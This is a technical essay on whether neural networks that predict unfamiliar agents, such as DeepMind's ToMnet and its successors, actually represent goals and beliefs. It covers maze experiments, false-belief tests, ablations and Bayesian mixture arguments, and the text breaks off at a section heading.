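# Does predicting unfamiliar agents show that a system models minds?

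## What does it mean to model a mind, and what makes an agent new?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to others and to use them to predict or explain what others do. The primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in an article asking whether chimpanzees have this capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) traces the experimental study of the question in animals to that article. More recently, computer scientists have trained neural networks to predict artificial agents from short records of their past behaviour, an approach called machine theory of mind. Some of these networks succeed with agents absent from their training data. It is harder to settle whether such success means that a network represents goals and beliefs, or only that the new agents resembled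 the old ones.

### One walk through a maze

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, each with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. A program moves through the maze one square at a time, and the episode ends when it reaches an object. In one episode, the program takes a long path to an orange object even though another object is nearer. A second system, shown only that episode, then predicts that the program will go to the orange object in a maze with a different layout, whatever square the program starts from.

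A single walk can reveal this much because of how the programs are rewarded. Each program earns between 0 and 1 for the object it reaches, with amounts that vary by program, and loses a fixed amount for every step. The penalty is 0.01 per step for most programs and 0.5 for a fifth of them. With the higher penalty, a detour of two extra steps loses a full point, more than any object can earn, so these programs nearly always take the closest object. A long detour therefore rules out the higher penalty and shows that the program earns considerably more for the orange object than for the one it passed. A walk to the closest object is much less informative, because either a high reward for that object or a high step penalty could explain it. After such a walk, the trained system made a more cautious prediction.

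The observer is the system that watches and predicts, and the agent is what it watches. The agent here is a program, but in other studies it is a trained network, an animal or a person. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's situations and actions, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. Few-shot prediction means predicting an agent's behaviour after seeing only a few of its trajectories. The observer in this example sees the whole maze and every move, but not the agent's rewards, its policy or any label that identifies it.

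The orange-seeking agent also sees the whole maze. In other experiments by the same group, the agent sees only a five-by-five window of squares around itself, a condition called partial observability. An agent's goal is what it is trying to obtain, here the object that earns it the most. Its belief is its representation of how the world is, such as where that object stands. Under partial observability, the belief can become false while the goal stays the same. For example, if the object moves while it is outside the window, the agent keeps heading for the old spot.

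### A working definition

There is no agreed definition of what an observer must have inside it to count as modelling a mind. Cuzzolin (2026) criticises the field for lacking a formal definition and proposes one in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*. The observer learns a mapping *f* from classes of agents to models, and each model *m* maps an environment to a set of "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, emotional state or most likely next decision. The definition is deliberately general, perhaps too general for this report's question. Because a next decision counts as an insight, a system that only predicts movements fits the formula, although Cuzzolin also wants a theory of mind to explain why agents act as they do.

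A stricter definition has to look at how the predictions come about. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take theory of mind to be a causal model of how mental states generate behaviour, whether or not that model resembles the human one. In the same spirit, an observer represents an agent's goal and belief if three conditions hold:

1. The observer has one internal variable that tracks the agent's goal and another that tracks its belief.
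2. The two variables can vary independently, so that any value of one can go with any value of the other.
3. The observer's predictions depend on both.

The observer estimates the agent's goal *ĝ* and belief *b̂* from what it has seen, then predicts the agent's next action *a* in situation *s* with probability P(a | s, *ĝ*, *b̂*). In at least some situations, changing either *ĝ* or *b̂* alone changes the prediction.

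The tracking condition is especially demanding for beliefs. When an observer and an agent have the same beliefs about the world, the observer can predict the agent from its own knowledge, without keeping a separate record of what the agent believes. Its predictions can show whether it keeps such a record only when their beliefs differ, most clearly when the agent is wrong. The philosophers Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman all made this point in reply to Premack and Woodruff, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

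The observer's variables for goals and beliefs must be independent, even if goals and beliefs are correlated in real agents. If everyone who wants coffee also believes that the café is open, the observer must still be able to represent somebody who wants coffee and believes that it is closed. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, build this separation into a network by hand. One variable holds an agent's preferences among places, another holds its beliefs about which places are open, and the network predicts the agent's destination from both variables and the path so far. A researcher can then intervene by changing one variable while holding everything else fixed, and see the new predicted destination.

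On the last condition, Bennett (1991) argues in *How to read minds in behavior* that belief and desire help to explain behaviour only in combination. We can infer what an animal wants from what it does only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. For example, an agent may walk east because it wants the orange object and believes that it is there, or because it wants the blue object and wrongly believes that the blue one is there. This ambiguity makes the inference hard for any observer, and it is why a variable for goals alone is not enough.

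### A rule that predicts the same thing

A behaviour rule can explain the opening prediction much more simply. Such a rule is a learned link from observable circumstances to actions that mentions no goal or belief. One such rule is that an agent that made a detour to a colour goes to that colour next time. In the new maze, this rule also predicts that the agent will go to the orange object.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine an engineer who has heard of the mirror test. In this test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the dot. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot enters its sensory field. The robot passes, but its success teaches us nothing about self-recognition. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in their work on a *minimal theory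 of mind*, describe a thief, Hannah, who steals only when she cannot see other people's eyes. Her method works because people usually cannot see her when she cannot see their eyes. That is a fact about their minds, but she only has to detect eyes. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether chimpanzees do anything more than this.

A behaviour rule can also be right most of the time. In a task that Muchovej and colleagues designed, a character stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. The character believes that each container holds apples, oranges or both, which makes nine possible beliefs, and likes one or both of the fruits, which makes three possible desires. Crossing the room makes sense only if the character expects only disliked fruit in the box and some fruit it likes in the basket. This is true of four of the 27 pairings of belief and desire.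 A rule that ignores the character's mind and always answers "the box" therefore agrees with a full belief-and-desire model in about 85% of the pairings, and only the other four can distinguish the rule from the model.

The detour rule arguably contains a goal variable, since it has to store a colour. An observer could likewise store the place where the orange object last stood inside the agent's window, and that record would behave much like a belief. Butterfill and Apperly call such links between an agent, an object and a location "registrations", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as belief-like. Whether the observer models minds depends on how it uses such a stored quantity, so finding one that correlates with a goal or a belief shows little.

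Suppose there are four goals and ten beliefs. One observer could learn 40 separate links from circumstances to actions, one for each pairing of a goal with a belief. Another could have a goal variable with four values, a belief variable with ten, and one procedure that combines them. If training covers all 40 pairings, the two observers may predict the same behaviour. If training omits one pairing, the first observer has no link for it, while the second still has both values and the procedure for combining them. The working definition counts only the second as representing goals and beliefs. This is why agents that differ from the training agents are of interest, and why it matters how they differ.

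### Six ways for an agent to be new

Let the observer train on maze agents that plan a route to a favourite object. An agent can then be new in at least six ways:

- A new episode of a known agent: an orange-seeker from the training set enters a maze with different walls.
- A held-out individual, absent from training but drawn from the same population: a network trained from a fresh random seed seeks orange, as many training agents did.
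- A new trait value, inside or outside the trained range: the training agents had windows three and seven squares wide, and the new agent's is five wide, or eleven.
- A held-out combination of a goal and a belief that each occurred in training, but never together: only blue-seekers ever believed the east corridor to be blocked, and now an orange-seeker believes it.
- A goal or belief whose content never occurred in training: the new agent heads for a corner and ignores every object.
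- A different kind of decision process: the new agent plans nothing, follows the left-hand wall and consumes whatever it meets.

These degrees are only roughly in order of increasing distance. A trait can also be new without changing behaviour. If each step reduced the training agents' reward by at most 0.5, an agent that loses 2 per step is well outside that range, but it takes the closest object, as the training agents nearly always did. The orange-seeker's belief about the east corridor likewise has no effect in a maze where the orange object is to the west. A test of any of these degrees needs situations in which the new feature changes what the agent does.

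Researchers emphasise different degrees of novelty. According to Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, the psychologist Geoff Bird considers the core of theory of mind to be generalising a trait across contexts within one individual, which is the mildest degree on the list. This is a real achievement, because the observer has to separate the agent's traits from the effects of the maze. But the detour rule also achieves it, so it is not enough to count as modelling a mind under the working definition. Rabinowitz and colleagues mostly used held-out individuals as their novel agents. Doering and colleagues test new agents separately from new patterns of belief, and they state that their method cannot learn goals and beliefs outside their predefined sets.

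The question is which of these degrees, if any, provides evidence that an observer has separate variables for goals and beliefs, and which provides evidence only of interpolation, meaning success on new cases within the range of the training cases. Cuzzolin expects theory of mind to help in rare situations, where past behaviour gives little guidance, but treats it as an open problem how an ability that develops from observation could make up for missing observations. A correct prediction would be stronger evidence of separate variables the further an agent lies from the training population, but it is also less clear why an observer would make one.

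### Why a criterion matters

People who use predictors of behaviour often want to know what people would do if circumstances changed, which even an accurate predictor may be unable to predict. Doering and colleagues give the example of models trained on mobility records, which can predict that people with a certain history tend to visit certain places but cannot predict where they would go if they believed one of those places was closed. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, instead urge more work on advanced AI that contains no models of people. Their main reason is that such systems allow independent checks: if a system designs a city's transit network without any knowledge of its human judges, their approval is better evidence that the design is good than if the system had also learned what they approve of. They add that a system with an accurate model of people is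 close to one that manipulates them, and that software bugs could do the most harm where the system's knowledge is about human preferences. They concede that models of people are hard to keep out, since even abstract puzzles reflect the people who set them. Anyone who wants a system without such models needs a way to tell whether a trained system has them anyway, and success at predicting strangers is an obvious but ambiguous sign. A criterion for whether a system models goals and beliefs would not be enough, because Kumar and Garrabrant also count a bare predictor of human approval as a human model, and such a predictor could undermine the check without representing any beliefs.

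## How does a trained network predict an agent it has never met?

The observer that predicted the walk to the orange object was ToMnet, a "theory of mind" neural network that Rabinowitz and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2018. Earlier programs for such tasks used a hand-written model of how agents plan to infer an agent's goals from its actions. ToMnet has no such model, so it has to learn from examples how agents tend to behave and how one agent differs from another.

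### The training task

ToMnet is trained on a long series of encounters, usually with a different agent each time. In each encounter, it receives a few past episodes of one agent and the start of a new episode, with the same agent in a different maze, and predicts what the agent will do next. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the network gives a higher probability to what the agent actually did. Over many encounters, the weights come to store what is useful for predicting agents in general, such as the fact that they walk around walls. The network has to learn whatever is peculiar to one agent from that agent's past episodes. Computer scientists call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

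Once trained, ToMnet predicts a new agent by computing a summary of that agent's past episodes, without changing its own weights. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the weights a general theory of mind and the summary an agent-specific theory of mind. They compare the two to a prior and a posterior in Bayesian statistics, which are what one expects before and after seeing the evidence. Nothing in the task refers to minds, so the label "theory of mind" does not show what the network represents.

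All but the simplest experiments used 32 million encounters, in two million batches of 16. As Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger objected that an infant who learned to infer goals this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for six months. This objection is about how people learn, and a network could learn differently and still end up modelling minds. But the number also matters for what counts as a new agent, because after 32 million encounters a network has probably seen agents very similar to most of those the same procedure can produce.

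### Three networks in one

ToMnet has three parts. The character net reads the past episodes. It turns each past trajectory τ into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and adds up the lists:

*c* = *f*(τ₁) + *f*(τ₂) + … + *f*(τₙ)

Here *f* is a neural network, and *c* is the character embedding, which has two numbers in some experiments and eight in others. The order of the episodes does not affect the sum. If there are no past episodes, *c* is zero, and the prediction is based on what agents in the population have in common.

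The mental state net reads the current episode up to the previous step, together with *c*:

*m* = *g*((s₀, a₀), …, (sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁); *c*)

The mental state embedding *m* is much larger than *c*. It has 32 numbers for each of the maze's 121 squares, so it could hold a map of where things were earlier in the episode.

The prediction net takes *c*, *m* and the current state of the maze, and computes the probability of each possible next action, P(a | sₜ, *c*, *m*). It also estimates, for each object, the probability that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode. Its last output is a successor representation, a map of where the agent will spend its time from now on:

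SR(s) = (1/Z) Σₖ γᵏ · [sₜ₊ₖ = s]

The bracket equals 1 if the agent stands on square s after k more steps, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ makes later steps count for less, and Z makes the values add up to 1. Rabinowitz and colleagues used discounts of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so that ToMnet had to predict both the next few squares and the rest of the route.

None of these outputs is a goal or a belief. If ToMnet has variables for them, they are in *c* and *m*. An agent's favourite object stays the same from maze to maze, so past episodes reveal it and *c* can carry it. A belief about where that object is differs in every maze, so only *m* can carry it. The design allows this division, but training does not enforce it, because it optimizes only for accurate predictions.

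### Random agents, planners and trained networks

The simplest agents had no goals and ignored the maze. Each chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to pick random numbers that add up to one. Its parameter α controls how even the numbers are. With α = 0.01, one action nearly always gets almost all the probability, while with α = 3 the probabilities are usually much more even. They called the agents drawn with a given α a species, and trained a separate ToMnet for each species on 1,000 of its agents.

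ToMnet received at most ten single moves by a new agent, each from a different maze, and then predicted the agent's first move in another maze. Its predictions were close to the best possible Bayesian predictions for the agent's species, but they were worse for species it had not trained on. When it trained on both very regular and very random agents, it learned to allow for both kinds. These agents had no goals or beliefs, so predicting them cannot require representing any. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not find the result surprising, because networks that train on many related prediction problems generally learn to approximate Bayesian inference.

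The next agents were planners. They saw the whole maze, so their beliefs were always true, and an algorithm computed their best move from every square. Their rewards for the four objects also came from a Dirichlet distribution, with α = 0.01. At that setting, about 87% of agents have more than 99% of their total reward on a single object. Each agent had its own reward function, but in practice nearly all of them sought one of four colours.

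In one experiment, ToMnet received only one move from each of up to ten past mazes. Its predictions improved with the number of moves. Even with none, they were better than chance, because the planners all act similarly in some situations, such as when leaving corners. When *c* was limited to two numbers and plotted for 100 agents, the agents separated by favourite colour, including when ToMnet had trained only on predicting the next action. By the working definition, *c* tracks the agent's goal, although the agents in this population differed in little else.

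When an agent's earlier moves suggested a preference for pink, ToMnet still predicted that it would take the blue object if it was shut in a chamber where only blue was within reach. This prediction went beyond the rule that an agent goes to the colour it went to before. Taking blue is the best move there even for an agent that prefers pink, because consuming any object ends the episode and so avoids the penalty for further steps. ToMnet had therefore learned how a preference and a layout together lead to a choice, but it could have learned this from closed chambers in training, since random walls sometimes trap an agent.

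The last population consisted of neural networks that had learned by trial and error from rewards. Their mazes contained a fifth object, a subgoal. An agent earned 1 for reaching the subgoal and another 1 for its favourite object, and consuming any of the other three objects ended the episode without a reward. There were three species:

- Blind agents received only their own previous action and reward, and had a memory.
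- Memoryless agents saw a five-by-five window around themselves.
- Sighted agents with memory had the same window and could also remember what they had seen.

ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents: three species, four favourite objects and ten random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices made while a network trains, including its initial weights. Another 120 agents, which differed from the training agents only in their seeds, were used for testing. The agents were less varied than these numbers suggest, because the researchers produced the four favourite objects by relabelling the objects in the input of the same network. A network that has learned to seek blue will seek pink if the signals for blue and pink are swapped. The researchers also trained agents from 33 seeds for each condition, kept the 20 that earned the most reward, and divided those at random between training and test, so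 the held-out agents were also competent and came from the same procedure.

ToMnet predicted the held-out agents almost as well as the training agents. Its average loss for the next action, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true action, was 0.73 for held-out agents and 0.72 for training agents. A loss of 0.73 corresponds to a probability of about 48%. Guessing evenly among the five actions would give 20%, or a loss of 1.61. The small gap between held-out and training agents shows that ToMnet did more than memorise individuals. But because the new agents were about as easy to predict as the familiar ones, we can learn little from this test about how ToMnet copes with unfamiliar behaviour.

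Removing parts of the network showed how much each contributed to its predictions. For held-out agents, the next-action loss was 1.12 with neither the character net nor the mental state net, 0.98 with only the mental state net and 0.86 with only the character net. The losses for predicting which object the agent would consume were 0.36, 0.30 and 0.16, in the same order, and 0.14 for the full network. Most of the improvement in predicting the object therefore came from past episodes. The current episode, the only possible source for a belief about the present maze, added little. When the researchers gave the full network a different agent's character embedding, *c*, its next-action loss rose to 1.69, which is worse than giving every action equal probability. The predictions therefore depend on *c*, but the swap replaces everything in *c* at once, including the favourite object and the species,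 so it cannot show that ToMnet has a separate variable for the goal.

The researchers could find no structure in an eight-number embedding. They then added an information bottleneck, a penalty on the amount of information the embedding carries. Under this penalty, two of the numbers separated the three species, two others separated the favourite objects, and the remaining four carried no information. The memoryless agents also fell into two clusters that the researchers had not known about, one that explored the maze by following the left-hand wall and one that followed the right-hand wall. Following a wall is a habit of movement and involves no belief about where anything is. The character embedding had encoded whatever regularities helped prediction, whether or not a mental state lay behind them.

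### Objects that move out of sight

To test for beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to create situations in which agents could be wrong. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, the four other objects had a 0.1 probability of instantly trading places at random. The agent could react immediately to a swap inside its window, but it could react to a swap outside the window only after coming across the change. ToMnet's input covered the whole maze, including every swap. In the first version, all agents had memories and five-by-five windows. ToMnet trained on 40 of them and was tested on 40 others, with four past episodes of each.

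The test imitates the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology. A child watches a doll, Sally, put a toy in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, moves the toy to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. In the maze version, the researchers forced an agent along a fixed path. The agent saw its favourite blue object, walked away from it to reach the subgoal, and would then normally turn back. At the subgoal, the objects either traded places or stayed where they were. The researchers measured how much the swap reduced the probability P(back) that the agent would turn back:

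reduction = (P(back | no swap) − P(back | swap)) / P(back | no swap)

The researchers varied the length of the path so that the blue object's original place was sometimes inside the agent's window and sometimes outside it. The swap made the agents far less likely to turn back when that place was within two squares, and so inside the window, but made no difference when it was farther away. ToMnet predicted both results.

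Since the researchers had built these paths by hand, they repeated the comparison in randomly generated mazes. They let each agent walk to the subgoal, kept the episodes in which it had seen its favourite object on the way, and compared its action probabilities with and without a swap. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The true agents again reacted to swaps within two squares and ignored the rest. ToMnet predicted strong reactions to nearby swaps and weaker ones to distant swaps, with no sharp boundary, so it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. For longer stretches of behaviour, it correctly predicted that agents would eventually adjust even to swaps they had not seen.

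Another ToMnet was trained on agents whose windows ranged from three to nine squares wide. It had to infer from past episodes how far each agent could see. It correctly predicted that agents with the widest windows would react to more distant swaps than agents with the narrowest.

The result that most surprised the researchers came from a ToMnet trained only on episodes without swaps. The agents in those episodes were the same ones as before, and they had learned in mazes with swaps. In the test with swaps, its curves had the same shape as before.

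| Agents | ToMnet trained on | Test agents | How the test agents were new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 1,000 per species | Fresh draws from the same species | Held-out individuals |
| Random agents | One species | Agents from another species | New trait value: more random or more regular behaviour |
| Planners | Random draws of rewards | Random draws of rewards | Held-out individuals |
| Trained networks of three species | 120 agents | 120 agents from other seeds | Held-out individuals |
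| Agents with five-by-five windows, swaps in training | 40 agents | 40 agents from other seeds | Held-out individuals |
| Agents with mixed windows, swaps in training | 40 agents per window size | 40 per window size, from other seeds | Held-out individuals with familiar window sizes |
| The same agents, no swaps in training | The same agents | The same test agents | Held-out individuals who, for the first time, can be wrong about where an object they have seen now is |

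### Beliefs or distances

Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that ToMnet implicitly learns that agents act on lasting representations of the world, even when those representations are mistaken. They think an observer can acquire this kind of theory of mind just by watching competent agents that see only part of their surroundings. They call the network very straightforward and do not credit the result to any special feature of it.

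ToMnet may instead have learned that an agent's next action depends almost entirely on what is near it, a rule that involves distances but not beliefs. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) include simulated false-belief tests among the tasks a network could solve from positions and distances. They call this a potential shortcut and do not claim to have shown that any network uses it. More generally, they argue that training rewards a network only for its score, so a network need not think about beliefs to solve a task that people would solve that way.

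The rule about distance explains much of these results. Both tests measure how much a prediction changes when objects move, and an observer that ignores everything far from the agent will predict no change after a distant swap. The rule also fits the lack of a sharp boundary, because an object's influence could fade gradually with distance. Uncertainty about how far the agent can see cannot explain this fading in the first version of the experiment, where every agent had the same five-by-five window. But a network that did represent the window might still blur its edge, since networks often approximate an abrupt change with a smooth curve.

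In its simplest form, the rule does not explain why an agent would turn back when nothing has moved. The blue object is then outside the agent's window, and an observer that used only information about what is near the agent would have no reason to predict a return. The observer also needs something like a registration, in Butterfill and Apperly's sense, of where the agent last saw the object. ToMnet could keep one in *m*, since the mental state net receives the full maze at every earlier step. However, the published results measure only changes in the prediction, so they do not show how confidently ToMnet predicted the return in the first place.

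Mixed windows also complicate the rule, because no single distance works for every agent and the observer has to estimate one for each from its past behaviour. This estimate is a variable for how far the agent can see, or at least for how far away things can be and still affect it. That is very different from a variable for what the agent believes about a particular object.

Testing a ToMnet trained without swaps rules out one simple explanation, that ToMnet had memorised how agents behave after a swap. In its training episodes, an object that an agent had seen was always still in the same place, so the data would look the same whether agents went to where the object was or to where they had last seen it. In the test, these places differed for the first time, and ToMnet's predictions followed the agent's outdated view more than the true layout. One would expect this if ToMnet kept track of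 the agent's belief.

We would also expect this result if the observer had learned the rule about distance. Even without swaps, the training episodes contain plenty of evidence for that rule. An agent that has not yet found the blue object explores the same way whichever distant wall the object is behind. An observer can learn from this that the positions of distant objects barely affect an agent's next step, and apply this to objects that have just moved. The result therefore favours the belief account over memorisation, but does little to decide between the belief account and the rule about distance.

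A more telling test would compare two agents that have the same favourite object, stand on the same square and have the same surroundings, when only one of them has seen that object earlier in the episode. An observer that uses only the agent's present surroundings would predict the same action for both. Rabinowitz and colleagues used only episodes in which the agent had seen its favourite object, so their test does not make this comparison. They also did not hold out any pairing of a goal with a belief. Relabelling the objects gave them equal numbers of agents seeking each of the four objects, all with the same habits of perception and memory. When they trained without swaps, they held out cases in which an agent's belief conflicts with how the world is.

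A later replication came to a more sceptical conclusion. In the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin describe ToMnet-N, which has no mental state net and predicts an agent's path one action at a time. It also predicted trajectories accurately, including in a false-belief test. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin attribute this mostly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which were false-belief cases. They may be right about their own network, but their short paper contains no experiment that separates pattern recognition from inference about mental states. False-belief cases in the training data cannot fully explain the original ToMnet's results, since the same curves appeared when it was trained without any.

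### Predicting what an agent reports

An agent's behaviour reveals only the beliefs it acts on, so Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to predict beliefs directly. They first gave the agents an extra output that estimated, at every step, where each object was. For each object, this output assigned a probability to each of the 121 squares and to the possibility that the object was absent. They then trained ToMnet to predict these estimates from the agents' behaviour alone, using the agents' actual estimates to correct its predictions.

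ToMnet predicted that an agent's estimates would change after a swap inside its window but not after one outside it. It also predicted that agents with wider windows would notice more distant swaps, though without a sharp boundary. With an information bottleneck, two numbers in the character embedding represented how far the agent could see, and three others represented its favourite object. The favourite objects were arranged in the same way for all sighted agents, whatever their window size. For blind agents, whose behaviour reveals no preference, the embedding represented none.

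The favourite object and the range of vision occupy different parts of *c*, which is some evidence that the network represents them as independent variables. But how far an agent can see is a lasting trait that may lead to false beliefs, not a belief itself. A belief about where the blue object is now would have to be in *m*, and the researchers did not look for one there. Training also paired every favourite object with every range of vision, so nothing in the training data would have led the network to mix the two.

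Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that the agents' reported beliefs do not cause their actions. An agent computes both its policy and its reports from the same internal state, so altering a report would not change how the agent acts. A network that accurately predicts the report has therefore predicted how the agent would answer a question about the world, but not necessarily the representation that guides its actions.

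ToMnet's prediction net likewise produces its predicted belief as one of several outputs, alongside the predicted action. Changing the predicted belief would not change the predicted action, so the belief output does not meet the working definition, which requires a variable that the predictions depend on. The two outputs share earlier layers, which might contain a belief variable, but the accuracy of the belief output cannot establish that the action output uses it.

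The method also needs the agents' estimates as labels. The researchers could read these directly because they had built the agents, but nobody can do this with a person. They doubt the approach will scale in this form, both for this reason and because an observer cannot predict another agent's beliefs about every aspect of the world. They suggest people might learn from partial access to their own mental states.

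### What later networks changed

In ToMnet, the character embedding is one more input to a prediction net whose weights are the same for every agent. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, gave past behaviour a larger role. Their network, Trait-ToM, computes from an agent's past episodes some of the weights of the prediction net itself:

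prediction = W₂ · σ(W₁ · *x* + b₁) + b₂

Here *x* combines the current state and the mental state embedding, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A second network generates W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ from the character embedding, so each new agent gets a slightly different prediction net without further training.

The agents had to pick up a key of their favourite colour and take it to the door of that colour. There were 32 types: four colours, two ways of searching (walking at random or guessing a place and checking it) and four window sizes. During training, the observers also received labels for the agent's current intention, which was to find an object, go to it or pick it up. When all the types appeared together in training, Trait-ToM was 82% accurate at predicting the intentions of the agents that guess and check, compared with 76% for ToMnet.

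Nguyen and colleagues also trained both networks on agents with one window size and one way of searching at a time, without returning to earlier agents. In the harder of two training orders, accuracy fell to 55% for Trait-ToM and 47% for ToMnet, so both networks clearly relied on seeing a varied population all at once. Trait-ToM was also better than ToMnet at predicting the intentions of agent types it had not yet seen in training, a modest test of new trait values.

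In a test where doors traded places, both networks predicted the effect of the swap well. For agents with the narrowest windows, the correlation between the predicted and true change in behaviour was 0.936 for Trait-ToM and 0.929 for ToMnet. These networks had trained in mazes that could contain swaps, and the test again measured changes in predicted behaviour, so the rule about distance could explain this success too. Doering and colleagues make the related criticism that both networks' embeddings may mix factors that resemble beliefs with factors that resemble desires, so a researcher cannot directly change one without changing the other.

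*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) trained a version of ToMnet for teams of two in a simulated kitchen, where the players put onions in pots and serve soup. The observer is one of the players and sees only what that player sees. It averages the embeddings of past episodes instead of adding them, so the number of episodes can vary. It also takes its own role into account, because its partner's behaviour depends on what it does. It predicts the partner's next action and whether the partner likes or dislikes each event on a list, such as delivering a soup. A separate model then uses the embeddings to plan.

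Sequeira and colleagues used seven kinds of player, such as cooks, servers and players who merely follow their partner around, and trained a pair of players for each of the 21 combinations of two different kinds. Each soup was worth 20 points. With four past episodes of the partner, the system scored an average of 23.5 points per game, against 10.9 for a planner that used no information about the partner. Without past episodes, the system had to build its summary from the first half of the game and lost most of its advantage, scoring 12.5 points against the planner's 10.6.

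The predictions also showed the difference. With past episodes, the network identified the partner's kind almost with certainty from the first step. Without them, its average probability for the right kind rose during the game but never exceeded 0.89. Sequeira and colleagues call the partners in this condition unknown teammates, but they chose these partners from the same trained players that had produced the training data. The partner was therefore a known agent in a new episode, and the system lacked a record of its past games.

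Researchers still use such networks for cooperation. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a ToMnet-style network that estimates a partner's intentions, such as taking an onion from the pile, in a similar kitchen game. The game supplies the correct labels during training, and the network can attribute only intentions that its designers listed in advance.

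## Why can success with new individuals need no goals or beliefs?

An observer can predict agents it has never met if it knows the population they come from. For example, the simplest agents that Rabinowitz and colleagues gave to ToMnet have no goals or beliefs, and a short formula gives the best possible prediction of their behaviour.

### One observed move

Let π₁, …, π₅ be the fixed probabilities with which one of these agents picks its five actions. The observer does not know them, but it can know how they vary across the species. In a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, the density of a set of probabilities is proportional to

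π₁^(α−1) · π₂^(α−1) · … · π₅^(α−1)

Suppose that the observer has seen N moves, and that action i occurred nᵢ times. An agent with these probabilities makes those moves with probability π₁^n₁ · … · π₅^n₅. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add up, and the result is another Dirichlet distribution with α + nᵢ in place of α for each action. The average of πᵢ under such a distribution is the parameter for action i divided by the sum of all five parameters:

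P(next action is i) = (nᵢ + α) / (N + 5α)

After a single observed move, the probability that the agent repeats it is therefore (1 + α) / (1 + 5α), which is about 0.96 for α = 0.01 and 0.25 for α = 3. After five identical moves, these probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.40. The prior works like α imaginary earlier sightings of each of the five actions, so one real move outweighs the prior when α = 0.01 but hardly matters when α = 3, which amounts to 15 imaginary sightings.

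The formula uses only the counts, so the walls, the objects and the order of the moves make no difference. The counts are a sufficient statistic, which means a summary that keeps everything relevant to the prediction. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited ToMnet's character embedding to two numbers, the embedding arranged these agents by their most frequent action and how often they had taken it.

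An observer trained on one species can predict another very badly. If it has learned α = 0.01 and observes an agent from the species with α = 3, it gives a repetition a probability of 0.96, although agents of that species repeat a move only a quarter of the time. Its average loss for the second move is 3.50, more than twice the 1.61 it would get by giving every move equal probability. The opposite mistake is less severe. An observer that has learned α = 3 has an average loss of 1.40 on the more regular agents, where the right prior would give 0.21. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared such errors with exact Bayesian calculations and concluded that each ToMnet had learned a prior for its own species.

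Now suppose that half of the training agents come from each species. The observer cannot infer an agent's species from its first move, since each action is equally likely in both species. If the second move repeats the first, the probability that the agent belongs to the regular species rises from 50% to 79%, and if it differs, the probability falls to about 5%. The observer has learned something general about the individual from two moves, namely how regular its behaviour is. The agent has no mental state for the observer to represent, although one might call this inference a judgement of character.

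### A stranger among known types

The same reasoning covers agents that respond to their surroundings. Let the training population contain several types of agent, and let πₖ be the policy of type k. After a history h of observed behaviour, the best prediction in situation s is an average over the types:

P(a | s, h) = Σₖ P(k | h) · πₖ(a | s)

Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

P(k | h) ∝ P(k) · πₖ(a₁ | s₁) · … · πₖ(aₙ | sₙ)

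If the agents have memories, s has to include what has happened so far in the episode.

The maze might have four types of agent, one for each favourite colour. When an agent walks past the blue object to reach the orange one, three of the types would be very unlikely to take that route, so their weights drop to almost zero. The observer then predicts that the agent will do what the remaining type would do in the new maze. A researcher may call this type "orange-seeker", but the calculation would be the same if the types had numbers instead of names and each policy were a long table of situations and actions.

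It takes only one more step to see why this works for strangers. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence of actions is a sum over types, so it is at least as large as the contribution of any single type j. Taking negative logarithms gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of type j + ln(1 / P(j))

With 120 equally common types, the last term is about 4.8 for the entire sequence, or less than 0.05 per action over 100 actions. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding bound for an agent that is one of the known types. But the inequality holds for any sequence of actions, so a stranger's inner workings do not matter. If the stranger acts much like some known type, the observer soon predicts the stranger's actions almost as well as if it had known from the start which type to use.

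That guarantee does not extend to a stranger unlike every known type. The weights must still add up to one, so they shift to whichever type fits best, even if it fits poorly. If an agent heads for a corner and the orange object happens to be there, the observer may put most of the weight on the type that seeks orange, and then mispredict the agent in the next maze.

An observer may still have variables for goals and beliefs. If it computed each policy from a goal and a belief, with k standing for the pair, the equation for the prediction would be the same.

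### Why training leads to the same predictions

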